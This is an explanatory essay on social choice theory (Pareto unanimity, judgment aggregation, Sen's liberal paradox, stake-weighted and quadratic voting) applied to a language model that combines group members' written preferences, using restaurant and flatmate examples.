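Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a restriction that lets more unanimous preferences count. It requires that there is a belief that, if all members shared it, would justify the preference for each of them. Suppose Ana thinks rain is 90 percent likely and Ben thinks it is 60 percent likely, and both would rather eat indoors than picnic if the chance of rain is above half. Their agreement counts because a shared belief of 70 percent would justify eating indoors for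 both. No shared belief would justify the duel for both men, or the dog for both flatmates.

### Facts that the members have not pooled

Members can hold identical beliefs and still agree on the wrong choice. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten. Ana and Ben each draw a ball, look at it secretly and put it back. They must then bet on whether the number of white balls drawn was even (none or two) or odd (one).

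Both happen to draw white. Ana reasons that Ben has a 90 percent chance of having drawn black, so she prefers to bet on odd. Ben reasons the same way. They agree on the bet, its odds and what they hope to win. But somebody who hears both answers can work out that each saw a white ball, because anyone who had seen a black one would have said even. So there were two white balls, and the unanimous choice is certain to lose.

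*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) argues that the restriction to agreed probabilities can require society to follow a preference that all the members would drop if they pooled their information. It adds that a planner who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the restriction already knows enough to pool their information.

Four friends may all prefer the same Thai restaurant although each knows of a different drawback: the prices have gone up, the heating is broken, the last bus leaves early, or the cook has changed. Each would accept any one of these drawbacks, but none would go if they knew all four. A rule that counts votes or adds up ratings would still choose the restaurant. A model that reads the friends' statements could be used to detect the problem if they mention the drawbacks, but people who are happy with a choice often don't.

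### Whether people may make their own mistakes

*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) sets out the two main defences of the unrestricted condition for a group whose members know each other's judgments and still disagree. The pluralist defence is that reasonable people can start from different assumptions, so their disagreement is no evidence that any of them is irrational. The liberal defence accepts that somebody has gone wrong but holds that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

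Both defences are reasonable when the members know what the others think, but much weaker when they don't. If Ana reads that Ben expects her to walk the dog, and still wants one because she is confident that he will give in, a model that overrules her is being paternalistic. But if she never knew what Ben expected, she has not chosen to take that risk. Telling her what he expects respects her right to make a mistake better than overruling her or carrying out her vote without telling her.

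Mongin would go further and discount some agreements where nobody is mistaken. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Everyone knows the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The cynics want the old ways to disappear but do not want the poor to become better off, since they might then demand more political power. The sentimentalists want to help the poor and keep the old ways. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. Mongin says an observer who has to rely on the citizens' reasons gets no guidance, because the two groups' reasons are opposed.

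This seems too strict, because it would also cast doubt on ordinary compromises. Ana might want Thai for the food and put up with the long walk, while Ben wants the walk and puts up with the food. They disagree about what is good about the evening, but both will get the evening they expect. Gilboa and colleagues make a better distinction when they say that tastes cannot be wrong but beliefs can. There is still something unpleasant about the cynics, but that is because they want other people to stay poor, not because their reasons differ from the sentimentalists'.

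### Voting on reasons and voting on conclusions

Ana, Ben and Cleo are deciding whether to cancel a hike. They agree that any one of three reasons would be enough: a storm is coming, the path is closed, or the buses are on strike. They believe the following.

| | Storm | Path closed | Bus strike | Cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cleo | No | No | Yes | Yes |
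| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

All three want to cancel the hike. But if they vote on each reason separately, they reject every reason by two to one. A rule that bases the decision on those votes sends them on the hike anyway.

This problem comes from judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine opinions on logically connected questions. According to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), the field began with a puzzle that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager called the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit restated it as the discursive dilemma, and he and Christian List then built the field's first impossibility theorem on it. In the original paradox, voting on the reasons can overturn a majority's conclusion. Nehring studied the sharper case in which it overturns a conclusion that everyone shares.

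His main example is a court with three judges. A defendant must pay damages if and only if he had a duty to take care, was negligent, and caused the damage by his negligence. Each judge rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three think the defendant should not pay. But a majority accepts each claim, so a court that votes claim by claim makes him pay.

Changing the threshold solves both problems. The hikers can accept a reason if at least a third of them believe it. Anyone who wants to cancel believes at least one of the three reasons, so if everyone wants to cancel, at least a third of the hikers must believe the same reason. The judges can instead require more than two thirds of them to accept a claim. If all three claims pass, fewer than a third of the judges reject each one, so at least one judge accepts all three and favours damages.

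No threshold works for slightly more complicated questions. Suppose six people agree to accept a proposal if at least two of four reasons hold. At one meeting, all six believe the first reason, two of them also believe the second, another two the third, and the last two the fourth. Everyone believes two reasons and so favours the proposal, but the group accepts it only if two believers are enough to establish a reason. At another meeting, three people believe only the first reason and the other three believe only the second. Everyone opposes the proposal, but the group rejects it only if three believers are not enough. No single threshold meets both requirements. Nehring proved that using different thresholds for different reasons doesn't help either. For questions like this one, any rule that settles each reason separately must sometimes overrule a unanimous conclusion, unless a single member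 dictates the result.

One solution is to let the reasons and the conclusion influence each other. Nehring describes a rule that picks the consistent set of answers whose least popular answer has the most support. It never overrules a unanimous conclusion, but it has odd side effects. In his example with seven judges, the court's finding on negligence flips when two judges change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care, even though nobody has changed their mind about negligence.

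These results matter for language models because a model working from written statements can easily end up voting on reasons. It does this when it lists the points most members agree on and then argues from them to a decision. In the hike case, it could explain persuasively that most of the group expects good weather, most believe the path is open, and most think the buses are running, and then recommend the hike.

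Statements can also help the model to avoid this. Ana may write that she saw a storm warning, Ben that he read a notice about the path, and Cleo that her brother drives a bus and is on strike. The two members who voted "no" on each reason then turn out not to have heard this information, rather than to have evidence against it, and the group has three good reasons to cancel. Even if the members keep their separate beliefs after reading these statements, their agreement is not spurious like the duellists', because they would all still want to cancel if they all adopted Ana's beliefs, or Ben's, or Cleo's.

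### Groups that decide on someone else's behalf

The judges' agreement is also sound by this test, since each judge's beliefs imply that no damages are due. Nehring still thinks a court may overrule it. He distinguishes groups whose members decide in their own interest from groups that share responsibility for a decision, and illustrates the difference with an investment.

Two investors are offered an investment that returns ten times the stake if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10 percent. One investor thinks the first event is 90 percent likely and the second 10 percent likely, while the other thinks the reverse. Each gives the investment a 9 percent chance and would decline. If we average their views on each event, however, both are 50 percent likely, which gives the investment a 25 percent chance. If the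 investors are partners who share the profit, Nehring thinks they should decline, because neither expects it to be profitable.

If they are trustees for a child, he thinks they may invest. They have no personal stake in the outcome, so their preferences count only as information. All the information is in their estimates of the two events, and it shouldn't matter that the person who is optimistic about one happens to be pessimistic about the other.

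The argument about the trustees is less secure than the one about the partners. As Nehring acknowledges, it has the odd result that each trustee would be right to decline if deciding alone, but the two together may invest. The argument also depends on how the trustees combine their estimates. If they take the geometric mean, each event gets 30 percent and the investment gets 9 percent again. But Nehring is right that unanimity among trustees or judges does not have the same force as unanimity among people who decide for themselves, because a trustee cannot claim a right to make mistakes with a child's money.

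### Preferences about other people's private affairs

Most people think that some matters are for one person to decide. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives as examples the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. He proved that even a very weak form of this idea can conflict with the Pareto condition.

His best-known example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out the two orders:

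- Prude: nobody reads it, then Prude reads it, then Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, then Lewd reads it, then nobody reads it.

If Prude may decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, "nobody" beats "Prude". If Lewd may decide whether he reads it or nobody does, "Lewd" beats "nobody". Both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto condition "Prude" beats "Lewd". Each of the three outcomes loses to another, so none is acceptable. If each man decides only for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead.

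On a ranked ballot, Lewd and Prude's shared preference that Prude read the book looks like any other. Written statements would show that it comes from each man's wish to control what the other reads. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd's "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption", while Prude sees less danger in reading the book himself than in letting Lewd read it. A model could therefore ignore the part of each preference that concerns the other man's reading. Prude would then want not to read the book, Lewd would want to read it, and the conflict would disappear.

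Deciding what counts as meddling is difficult. Ben's wish that Ana would stop playing the trumpet in her room concerns her private hobby, but it also concerns his sleep. Members may describe the same thing differently, one as a hobby and another as a nuisance. According to Mapping Ignorance, a popular science site, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that Sen's conflict can still arise when a theory of rights allows for such differences in perspective. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* extends the paradox to republican accounts of freedom and argues that assuming people have no awkward preferences is not an easy way to avoid the conflict.

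Another reply is that Prude and Lewd can make a deal. Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd agrees not to, and both prefer this outcome to the one they get when each decides for himself whether to read. On this view, people can trade their rights, so liberty and the Pareto condition are compatible. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would still rather not read it, so someone would have to check that he keeps his side of the deal.

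The simplest solution for a group that uses a model is to keep such matters out of the group decision. If four flatmates ask a model to choose a sofa, it should not also choose the colour of Cleo's bedroom walls, even if all four mention it. If Cleo is willing to repaint her room in return for something, she can say so. The drawback is that the flatmates will sometimes miss a deal that everyone would have liked.

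### Giving weight to anything besides welfare

A group may care about things besides its members' welfare, such as having a fair procedure or rewarding the people who did the work. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved in 2001 that any method that gives weight to such things must sometimes choose against a preference that everyone shares. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2004), a reply to critics, summarises the theorem. It applies to methods that score every complete description of the world, where the score depends on something other than people's welfare. The score must also be continuous in at least one good, meaning it changes only slightly when people get slightly more of that good.

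Suppose four flatmates can divide the chores by lottery or let the landlord's nephew assign them. Each would have a welfare of 5 either way, including any satisfaction from a fair procedure. A model adds up their welfare and gives the lottery one extra point for fairness, so the lottery scores 21 and the nephew's assignment scores 20.

Now suppose the nephew brings biscuits, which are worth 0.1 to each flatmate. His option rises to 20.4, but the lottery still wins with 21, even though all four flatmates now prefer to let him assign the chores. A smaller fairness bonus doesn't avoid the problem. As long as the bonus is positive and the score is continuous, some benefit will be large enough for everyone to want but too small to outweigh the bonus.

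The welfarism theorem reached a similar conclusion by requiring consistency between different profiles. This theorem needs only a single profile, so it is harder to dismiss for a group that makes only one decision. However, it depends partly on the continuity condition. A model that uses fairness only to break exact ties in total welfare never overrules a unanimous preference, since an option that everyone prefers always has the higher total. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because its choice between tied options is not continuous, and adding even a biscuit to the less fair option would reverse it. But few people who care about fairness would be satisfied with a principle that gives it so little weight.

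In a comment published under the same title, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted the theorem but objected that it does not establish welfarism as social choice theorists understand it. In that sense, welfarism also requires the same formula for every possible profile, which Kaplow and Shavell's result establishes only with further assumptions such as transitivity and independence. Suppose a model uses the least-misery rule for every group in which someone has a serious medical condition, and the sum rule for all other groups. Inside each group, only welfare matters, and the model never overrules a unanimous preference. But the choice of formula depends on whether someone has a serious medical condition, which is a fact other than welfare.

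Kaplow and Shavell agreed but said the point was irrelevant to their purpose. The principles they had in mind, such as making the punishment fit the crime, are for comparing options within a single society, and so is the flatmates' fairness bonus. This seems right about most ideas of fairness, but a group could still use facts about its members when it chooses a rule, before it starts to compare options.

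A group can also keep the Pareto condition and still give fairness a large role. It can first remove every option that everyone likes less than some other available option, and then choose the fairest of those that remain. But its choice can then depend on an option it doesn't choose. Suppose Ana and Ben can divide a job by lottery, which leaves them at welfare levels 5 and 5, by asking a friend to judge (8 and 3), or by letting the nephew decide (6 and 6). They consider the lottery the fairest procedure and the nephew the least fair. With only the lottery and the friend available, they choose the lottery. If the nephew becomes available too, the lottery is removed because both of them prefer his result to it, and they choose the friend. Many groups could accept this, but it conflicts with the kind of independence condition that Arrow used.

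Written statements can also show that a preference isn't unanimous. If Ana writes that she would gladly give up a biscuit for a fair lottery, she doesn't prefer the nephew's option, so there is no unanimous preference to overrule. A ballot that records only how much she would mind each set of chores would miss her preference for the lottery. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem is a good reason for a model not to add a fairness bonus when no member would give up anything for fairness, but it doesn't justify ignoring members who say they care about it.

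### A restated condition

The Pareto condition counts only the members' preferences. If four colleagues in a group chat all want a fifth, who isn't in the chat, to work on Saturday, they are unanimous only because nobody asked the fifth. Their agreement shows that the plan suits the four of them, but hardly bears on whether it is acceptable. In the cases of the judges and the trustees, too, the person who bears the consequences has no vote.

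We can therefore restate the condition. If every member prefers x to y, the group does not choose y, provided that:

1. the members are informed, meaning that each would still prefer x after learning the relevant facts that the others know;
2. their reasons are compatible, meaning that some single set of beliefs would justify the preference for all of them;
3. the choice between x and y affects only the members.

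The hikers meet all three provisos once they have read each other's messages, so a model should cancel the hike. The flatmates who want a dog fail the second, and the two people at the urn fail the first. The condition applies only to matters that the group decides together, so it doesn't determine what Prude or Lewd reads. When a proviso fails, the condition no longer rules out y, but that isn't a reason to choose y. A model that notices the problem can usually tell the members about it and let them choose again.

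Pluralists would reject the second proviso because they don't think incompatible beliefs make an agreement defective. Two friends who bet on opposite teams have incompatible expectations, and most people would let them bet. A defender of the proviso can answer that the friends are free to bet, and that the proviso only prevents a third party from citing their agreement as proof that the bet is good for them. This answer is less convincing when the third party is a model that has to decide whether to place the bet. People who hold the liberal view would also object to the first proviso if it allowed a model to overrule members who had declined to hear the facts.

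Mongin would think that the restated condition still applies too often, because it requires the group to follow the agreement between the cynics and the sentimentalists. People who believe that fairness matters independently of anyone's preferences would also find it too strong, because the four flatmates who want the biscuits meet all three provisos, so the condition rules out the fair lottery.

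A more practical objection, from someone who distrusts the model, is that the restated condition is harder to enforce. Under the original condition, a single decision against a unanimous preference proves a violation. Under the restated one, a model that chose Italian for four friends who all wanted Thai could claim that they were badly informed. The friends would then have to argue about what they knew, using a summary of their knowledge that the model wrote. One safeguard is to require the model to name the missing fact or the conflicting beliefs before it departs from a unanimous preference, so that the members can check the claim against their own messages.

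## Whether people with more at stake should have more say

The Pareto condition gives no guidance when even one member disagrees, as Dev does in the restaurant case. Ana, Ben and Cleo would each gain a little from the Thai restaurant, while Dev would lose a lot. Anonymity allows a rule to count all four preferences equally or to give Dev's more weight because of what he wrote. Choosing between these options is a moral question, which philosophers have mostly discussed in relation to elections.

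### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, so equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, meaning how well their life goes and not just their money or feelings. Ordinary practice already follows this idea to some extent. Towns settle local matters without asking the rest of the country, and people decide for themselves what to believe, because nobody else has much at stake. National elections also use unequal weights, since each citizen gets one vote and everybody else in the world gets none.

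Under the principle, people the group left out of the decision also get a say. If four colleagues decide that a fifth should work on Saturday, the fifth has the largest stake and should have the largest say.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar principle on the ground that people should be able to run their own lives. They describe three people facing three decisions, each of which matters a lot to one person and a little to the other two. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a flat. Ana wants a desk in the living room, Ben wants a bicycle rack in the hall, and Cleo wants quiet after ten. Each proposal is worth 6 to the person who wants it and −1 to each of the other two.

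| | Desk | Bicycle rack | Quiet after ten | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +6 | −1 | −1 | +4 |
| Ben | −1 | +6 | −1 | +4 |
| Cleo | −1 | −1 | +6 | +4 |
| Equal votes | Rejected, 2 to 1 | Rejected, 2 to 1 | Rejected, 2 to 1 | |
| Votes weighted by stake | Accepted, 6 to 2 | Accepted, 6 to 2 | Accepted, 6 to 2 | |

With equal votes, the flatmates get none of the three proposals, although each would rather have all three. So a series of majority votes can violate the Pareto condition even though no single vote does. Weighting each vote by what the voter stands to gain or lose solves the problem.

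The restaurant case works the same way. Ana, Ben and Cleo rated Thai at 6 and Italian at 5, so each has a weight of 1. Dev rated them at 0 and 6, so he has a weight of 6, and Italian wins by 6 to 3. The sum rule also chose Italian by 3, with 21 points to 18. The margins match because the weights on the Thai side add up to what its supporters would gain by going there, and Dev's weight is what he would lose. So the side with more weight is always the one whose option has the higher total.

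Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version, which lets the group give priority to people who are badly off. Before calculating the weights, the group transforms everyone's welfare by a function that makes a point count for more when it goes to someone with few points. With the square root, for example, Dev's weight is about 2.45 and each of the others' is about 0.21, so Dev would outweigh eleven mild opponents instead of five. Angell and Huseby reject this addition because they think a vote should reflect only how much the decision affects the voter, and that helping the worst-off is a separate aim.

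The proof needs a separate weight for each pair of options. If Dev rates the Thai restaurant at 0, the Italian at 6 and a Mexican one at 5, he has a lot at stake between Thai and Italian and very little between Italian and Mexican. A model that gave Dev's whole message extra weight would give him too much say between the Italian and the Mexican, the two places where he can eat.

One objection is that a group that knew everyone's stakes so precisely wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that stakes show how much a decision matters to people, but only a vote can reveal which outcome they want. This is a good answer for elections but a weaker one for written statements. Dev's message contains both Dev's stakes and Dev's preference, so a model that has estimated the weights can work out the winner itself. The remaining reasons for a vote are that it lets members correct the model's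 reading of them, and that people have an interest in making their own decisions, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think a theory of justice has to respect.

### Wanting something badly and needing it

A stake is different from a strong feeling, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly about an issue isn't usually enough to earn extra power. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, gives the classic argument for this distinction. He imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. That preference doesn't make the man's claim to other people's help with the monument as strong as a claim to help getting enough to eat.

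Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it depends only on their preferences, and objective otherwise. He thinks we use objective standards in practice, and that subjective ones lead to judgments of urgency that strike us as badly wrong. Suppose Ana writes that she has dreamed of Thai noodles all week and would give up a day's pay for them. She may want them more than Dev wants to avoid a rash, but most people would still think Dev has the stronger claim on the group.

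An obvious objection to objective standards is that they are paternalistic. If the monument matters more to the man than his dinner, a friend who cares about him should arguably care about it more too. Scanlon concedes that the reasons for preferring objective standards seem inconclusive and may be circular. But the objection is stronger against someone who stops the man from building his monument than against someone who declines to pay for it. Giving way to one person's preference about a restaurant is more like paying for the monument, because the other three people give something up.

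Religious diets are a harder case. If Dev won't eat at the Thai restaurant because its meat isn't halal, his reason seems closer to the monument example than to an allergy, yet many groups would treat it as seriously as an allergy. One possible explanation is that Dev is asking to be included in a meal rather than for help with a project, and people who don't share his faith can still see why being left out is bad. An objective standard can count being left out as a harm, but only if the people who write the standard think to include it.

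The opposing views are both old. The anthology *Preferences* opens with a quotation for each. The philosopher John Rawls denies that desires, however intense, are by themselves reasons in matters of justice. William James suggests that any demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake. A model that reads four messages has to take some position between the two, even if it has no instructions on the question.

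### Preferences that a group might leave out

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separates personal preferences, which concern what someone will enjoy, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. His example is a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire swimmers, swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting. By this standard, a model should not count Ben as supporting Thai food when he writes that he will go along with whatever Ana wants, and it should ignore his wish to see Dev squirm.

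This filter excludes kind preferences as well as spiteful ones. Suppose Cleo writes that she would slightly prefer Thai but would hate Dev to go hungry. Her concern for Dev is an external preference, so a strict application of Dworkin's distinction would count her as favoring Thai, even though she wants to go elsewhere. Brighouse and Fleurbaey worry less about votes cast for the good of others, because these mostly add to the majority for the better option. A group could reasonably discard wishes that others do badly and keep wishes that they do well, though this goes further than the objection to double counting.

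The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), defends filtering more broadly, arguing that decision makers can remove some preferences before adding up the rest. He argues that people also filter their own preferences, since someone who has to defend a demand in public will often drop the selfish or cruel part. How a group sets up its model can affect this filtering. Ben is unlikely to mention Dev's discomfort in a chat that Dev can read, but he might in a private message to the model.

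Another way to limit the weight of strong wishes is to ask which principles everyone could accept. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that developers should align AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process, because the systems' behaviour needs a justification that the people it affects could accept. They say that instructions to follow the user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, don't provide that justification and give too little guidance when several parties are involved, as when a model has to decide from four messages. Ana could hardly object to the principle that nobody should have to eat where the food will make them ill, since she might have been the one with the allergy. Dev could object to the principle that three mild preferences always beat one serious need. The friends might not agree on any principle about loathing.

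### The case for equal votes

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about justice as well as about what they want. They will also disagree about whose stake is larger. Ana may think Dev's hatred of Thai food is fussiness, while Dev may think an evening at a Thai restaurant would be as bad for him as an illness. If larger stakes earn more votes, someone has to decide whose stake is larger, and that person's opinion overrides everyone else's. Counting everyone once lets the group decide without first declaring anyone's opinion correct.

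Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people tend to misjudge each other's interests, usually in ways that suit themselves. If Dev loses because Ana estimated that he doesn't mind Thai food, he has reason to doubt that the group treats him as an equal. Equal votes are a form of equal treatment that everyone can see.

This argument defends anonymity and gives the group a reason to keep stakes off the ballot, so that the ballots contain nothing that could justify unequal weights. Some egalitarians also support equal weights, because they think nobody should be anyone's superior. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* cites Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson as holding that everyone who has a say should have an equal one, but argues that people can have different weights and still relate as equals when their stakes differ.

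Brighouse and Fleurbaey would say that equal votes aren't neutral either, because a group that gives Dev one vote in four treats him as if he had no more at stake than Ana. A follower of Waldron can answer that the group gives equal votes because nobody has the authority to rank the stakes, not because it thinks they are equal. This answer is convincing for Dev's loathing, which the friends disagree about, but much less so for his allergy. All four would presumably agree that the allergy gives him the most to lose, so by voting equally the group would ignore something that nobody disputes. Christiano himself limits the case for democracy to groups whose members have roughly equal stakes overall.

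Brighouse and Fleurbaey discuss whether less competent people should have less power, and propose unequal treatment only where the group can measure competence in a way it can publicly defend. Age is a crude measure of a child's competence, but everyone can see how it works and it humiliates nobody. Everyone above the age threshold counts equally. A group could apply the same test to stakes, giving extra weight to needs it can establish openly, such as an allergy, and otherwise giving each person one vote.

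Equal votes can also produce a lasting inequality. If the friends eat out every week and Dev is always in the minority, he never gets his way, even though his vote counts as much as anyone else's. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule conflicts with political equality in such cases. He says we can't explain what is unequal about being in a permanent minority if we ignore the power people have when many others vote the same way.

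### A model that weighs the stakes

Suppose the friends ask a language model to decide how much weight each message deserves. This partly meets Christiano's worry because, unlike Ana, the model has no dinner of its own at stake when it estimates how much Dev would suffer. But the company that runs it may have interests, for example if restaurants pay to appear in its recommendations.

Waldron's worry remains. The friends have replaced their four disputed opinions about stakes with a fifth, the model's, which always wins. The model may also make regular mistakes that no member would notice in a single evening, such as underrating people who describe their needs in mild words. If the same model advises millions of groups, the same people will lose out in many of them, whereas a friend who always misjudged Dev would do so in only one group.

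*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) compares AI systems to public health officials and car designers, who make contested decisions that nobody elected them to make. The paper suggests that people accept such decisions when democratic institutions oversee the people making them, and when those people can give reasonable justifications that others can challenge. A group can copy both conditions on a small scale by agreeing on a principle for weighing stakes before the model applies it, and by having the model report the weights it used so that Dev can object if the model misunderstood him.

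If the friends instead vote on the weights after reading the messages, the three who prefer Thai can vote Dev's weight down. The friends are more likely to agree on a fair principle in advance, when none of them knows who will need it. That only works for needs they can describe beforehand. For a need nobody anticipated, they have to trust the model's judgment, each other's goodwill, or a majority vote.

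### Persuading the others

Another option is to let reasons change how people vote, while every vote counts equally. Dev tells his friends about his allergy, they discuss it, and each casts one vote. If Ana, Ben and Cleo care about him, Italian wins four to none. The vote meets May's conditions, and the allergy still determines where they eat.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think someone may legitimately have more than a proportional effect on a decision if they get it by giving reasons that others accept, because the others then vote on their own judgment. Threats, bribes and charisma don't qualify. In their view, experts may persuade others but should not get extra votes. On this view, the director who mentions her rank in her message may explain why the budget matters, and then has one vote like everyone else.

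*Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (Dryzek and List, 2003) argues that groups need both discussion and voting. Most groups can't talk until everybody agrees, so they need a way to combine the views that remain. Discussion can make this easier, because people who have talked may agree on what the issue is, for example price, even if they disagree about how much to spend. If every member then has a favourite price and likes other prices less the further they are from it, majority voting on pairs of options doesn't produce cycles. The preference profiles that cause trouble in Arrow's theorem are still possible, but the group is less likely to have one.

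Vandamme (2023), in *The Right to Expressive Voting Methods*, treats voting as a substitute for hearing everyone out, which large groups don't have time to do. He wants ballots that let voters express more than a single cross does. But he doubts that voters should write down their preferences in a free format, partly because this might give undue influence to whoever combines the texts. A language model solves much of the time problem, but the risk of undue influence remains. A group could therefore use the model to pass on what each member said, and have the members vote themselves.

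This depends on the goodwill of the majority. If Ana, Ben and Cleo read about the allergy and still vote for Thai, equal votes give Dev no protection. It also depends on members reading the messages, which four hundred residents won't do even if four friends will.

### Claims of need that cost nothing

So far the members have rated honestly, but Cleo can swing the sum rule to Thai by falsely rating Thai 10 and Italian 0, and the others have as much reason to exaggerate. If all four use the ends of the scale, Thai gets 30 points and Italian gets 10. The sum rule then gives the same result as majority rule, and the ratings no longer carry any information about stakes. The least-misery rule is even easier to disrupt, because Cleo's false 0 for Italian is as low as Dev's honest 0 for Thai, so she alone can turn Dev's victory into a tie.

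When a group chooses between two options and people give up nothing by exaggerating, any rule that responds to how strongly they report their preferences will sometimes reward exaggeration. Suppose a rule picks Thai when Dev reports a mild preference for Italian, and Italian when he reports a strong one. Then Dev has a reason to report a strong preference even if his is mild. So a rule under which nobody ever gains by lying can take into account which restaurant Dev prefers, but not how strongly he prefers it.

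With three or more options, people may gain by misreporting even their rankings. If Ana and Ben vote for the Thai restaurant, Cleo for the Italian and Dev for the Mexican, Thai wins with two votes. If Dev likes Italian second best, he does better to vote for it and force a tie. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no reasonable rule for choosing one winner from members' rankings avoids such cases.

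- At least three options can win.
- The rule accepts every combination of rankings.
- The rule leaves nothing to chance.
- No member can ever get an option they like better by submitting a false ranking.

The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which one member always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

The theorem applies to written statements as well as rankings, because Gibbard's version covers any procedure without chance that turns people's submissions into one of three or more outcomes, whatever form the submissions take. Unless one member is a dictator, someone will sometimes find that the best thing to write depends on what the others write, even if a model reads every message carefully.

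It would help a little if the friends put the four messages in a hat and followed the one they drew. This method is anonymous and neutral between the restaurants, it never picks a place that everyone likes less than another, and nobody gains by lying. But it gives Dev only one chance in four, however serious his allergy. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk on AI and fairness, draws on Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions. A lottery weighted by stakes would give Dev two chances in three, but it would bring back the incentive to exaggerate and still send him to the Thai restaurant a third of the time. That seems too much risk to accept for the sake of proportionality.

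One of several replies to the incentive objection is Brighouse and Fleurbaey's point that once a group has fixed the weights, weighted majority voting between two options is no easier to manipulate than ordinary majority voting, since voters do best to vote honestly. So the group should set the weights based on facts, separately from the vote. People may still be tempted to lie when the weights are set. Dev might invent an allergy, for example, but the group can at least look into that.

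One advantage of reasons over ratings is that other people can sometimes check them. Nobody can show that Cleo's 0 for Italian food is false. But if she falsely writes that tomatoes give her migraines, her friends may remember that she ate pizza last week, and ordering it next week would also give her away. Dryzek and List similarly argue that discussion encourages honesty, because people who have to defend what they say in front of others risk their credibility if they lie. Experiments can test whether people respond to stated needs or distrust them.

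Both replies work best among people who know each other and meet again. They are weaker in a consultation where strangers write privately to a model, because anyone can submit a moving account of hardship without risk, and can ask another model to write it.

### Paying for emphasis from a budget

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to limit how much emphasis each person can use. In the economist Alessandra Casella's *Storable Votes* (2005), a committee votes on a series of proposals, and each member receives one vote per proposal but may save it and cast several votes on a later one. Members who care most about one issue can then win it by giving up influence on others.

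The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a similar scheme in 2014 for people who have interests in several places. As Angell and Huseby describe it, everyone gets equal voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. Goodin and Tanasoca see this as the correct reading of "one person, one vote". They object to proportional weights because people with more property would get more votes. Angell and Huseby answer that a sum of money isn't the same as a person's interest in it, so a billionaire's investment may matter less than a site that a few poor people need for their traditional way of life. But they admit that some rich people would sometimes have more influence under their principle.

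Storable votes measure intensity crudely. Suppose Ana cares three times as much about the desk as about the bicycle rack, and one more vote is equally likely to change the result in either case. Her best plan is to put all her votes on the desk, so she would vote as if she didn't care about the rack at all.

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and others developed, corrects this by making each extra vote on an issue cost more. Each member gets a budget of credits, and n votes on one issue cost n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. If Ana has 10 credits, her best plan is to buy three votes on the desk and one on the rack, because the first vote on the rack costs only 1 credit, while a fourth vote on the desk would cost another 7. In general, members do best to buy votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue. Those who exaggerate on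 one issue have fewer credits left for the others.

In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank 107 bills that were competing for money. Each lawmaker had 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill or one vote on each of 100 bills. An equal pay bill came first with 60 votes. This shows that politicians can use the method, but not that it gave them better priorities than ordinary voting would have.

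Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, asked two samples of California residents about four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot, and used the answers to simulate 10,000 sets of elections per sample. Storable votes and quadratic voting both let minorities win more often than majority voting did, and both increased the average benefit to voters. Quadratic voting did better on average, but it more often let a minority win when the majority had more to lose. These results are simulations based on a survey in which nothing depended on the answers.

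Members can still vote strategically under a budget, as Gibbard's theorem would lead one to expect. Those who expect to win an issue anyway will save their credits for another. Quadratic voting also rewards collusion. Casting four votes on one issue takes 16 of Ana's credits, but if she and Ben cast two each, they use only 8 between them. Friends in a group chat can easily arrange this.

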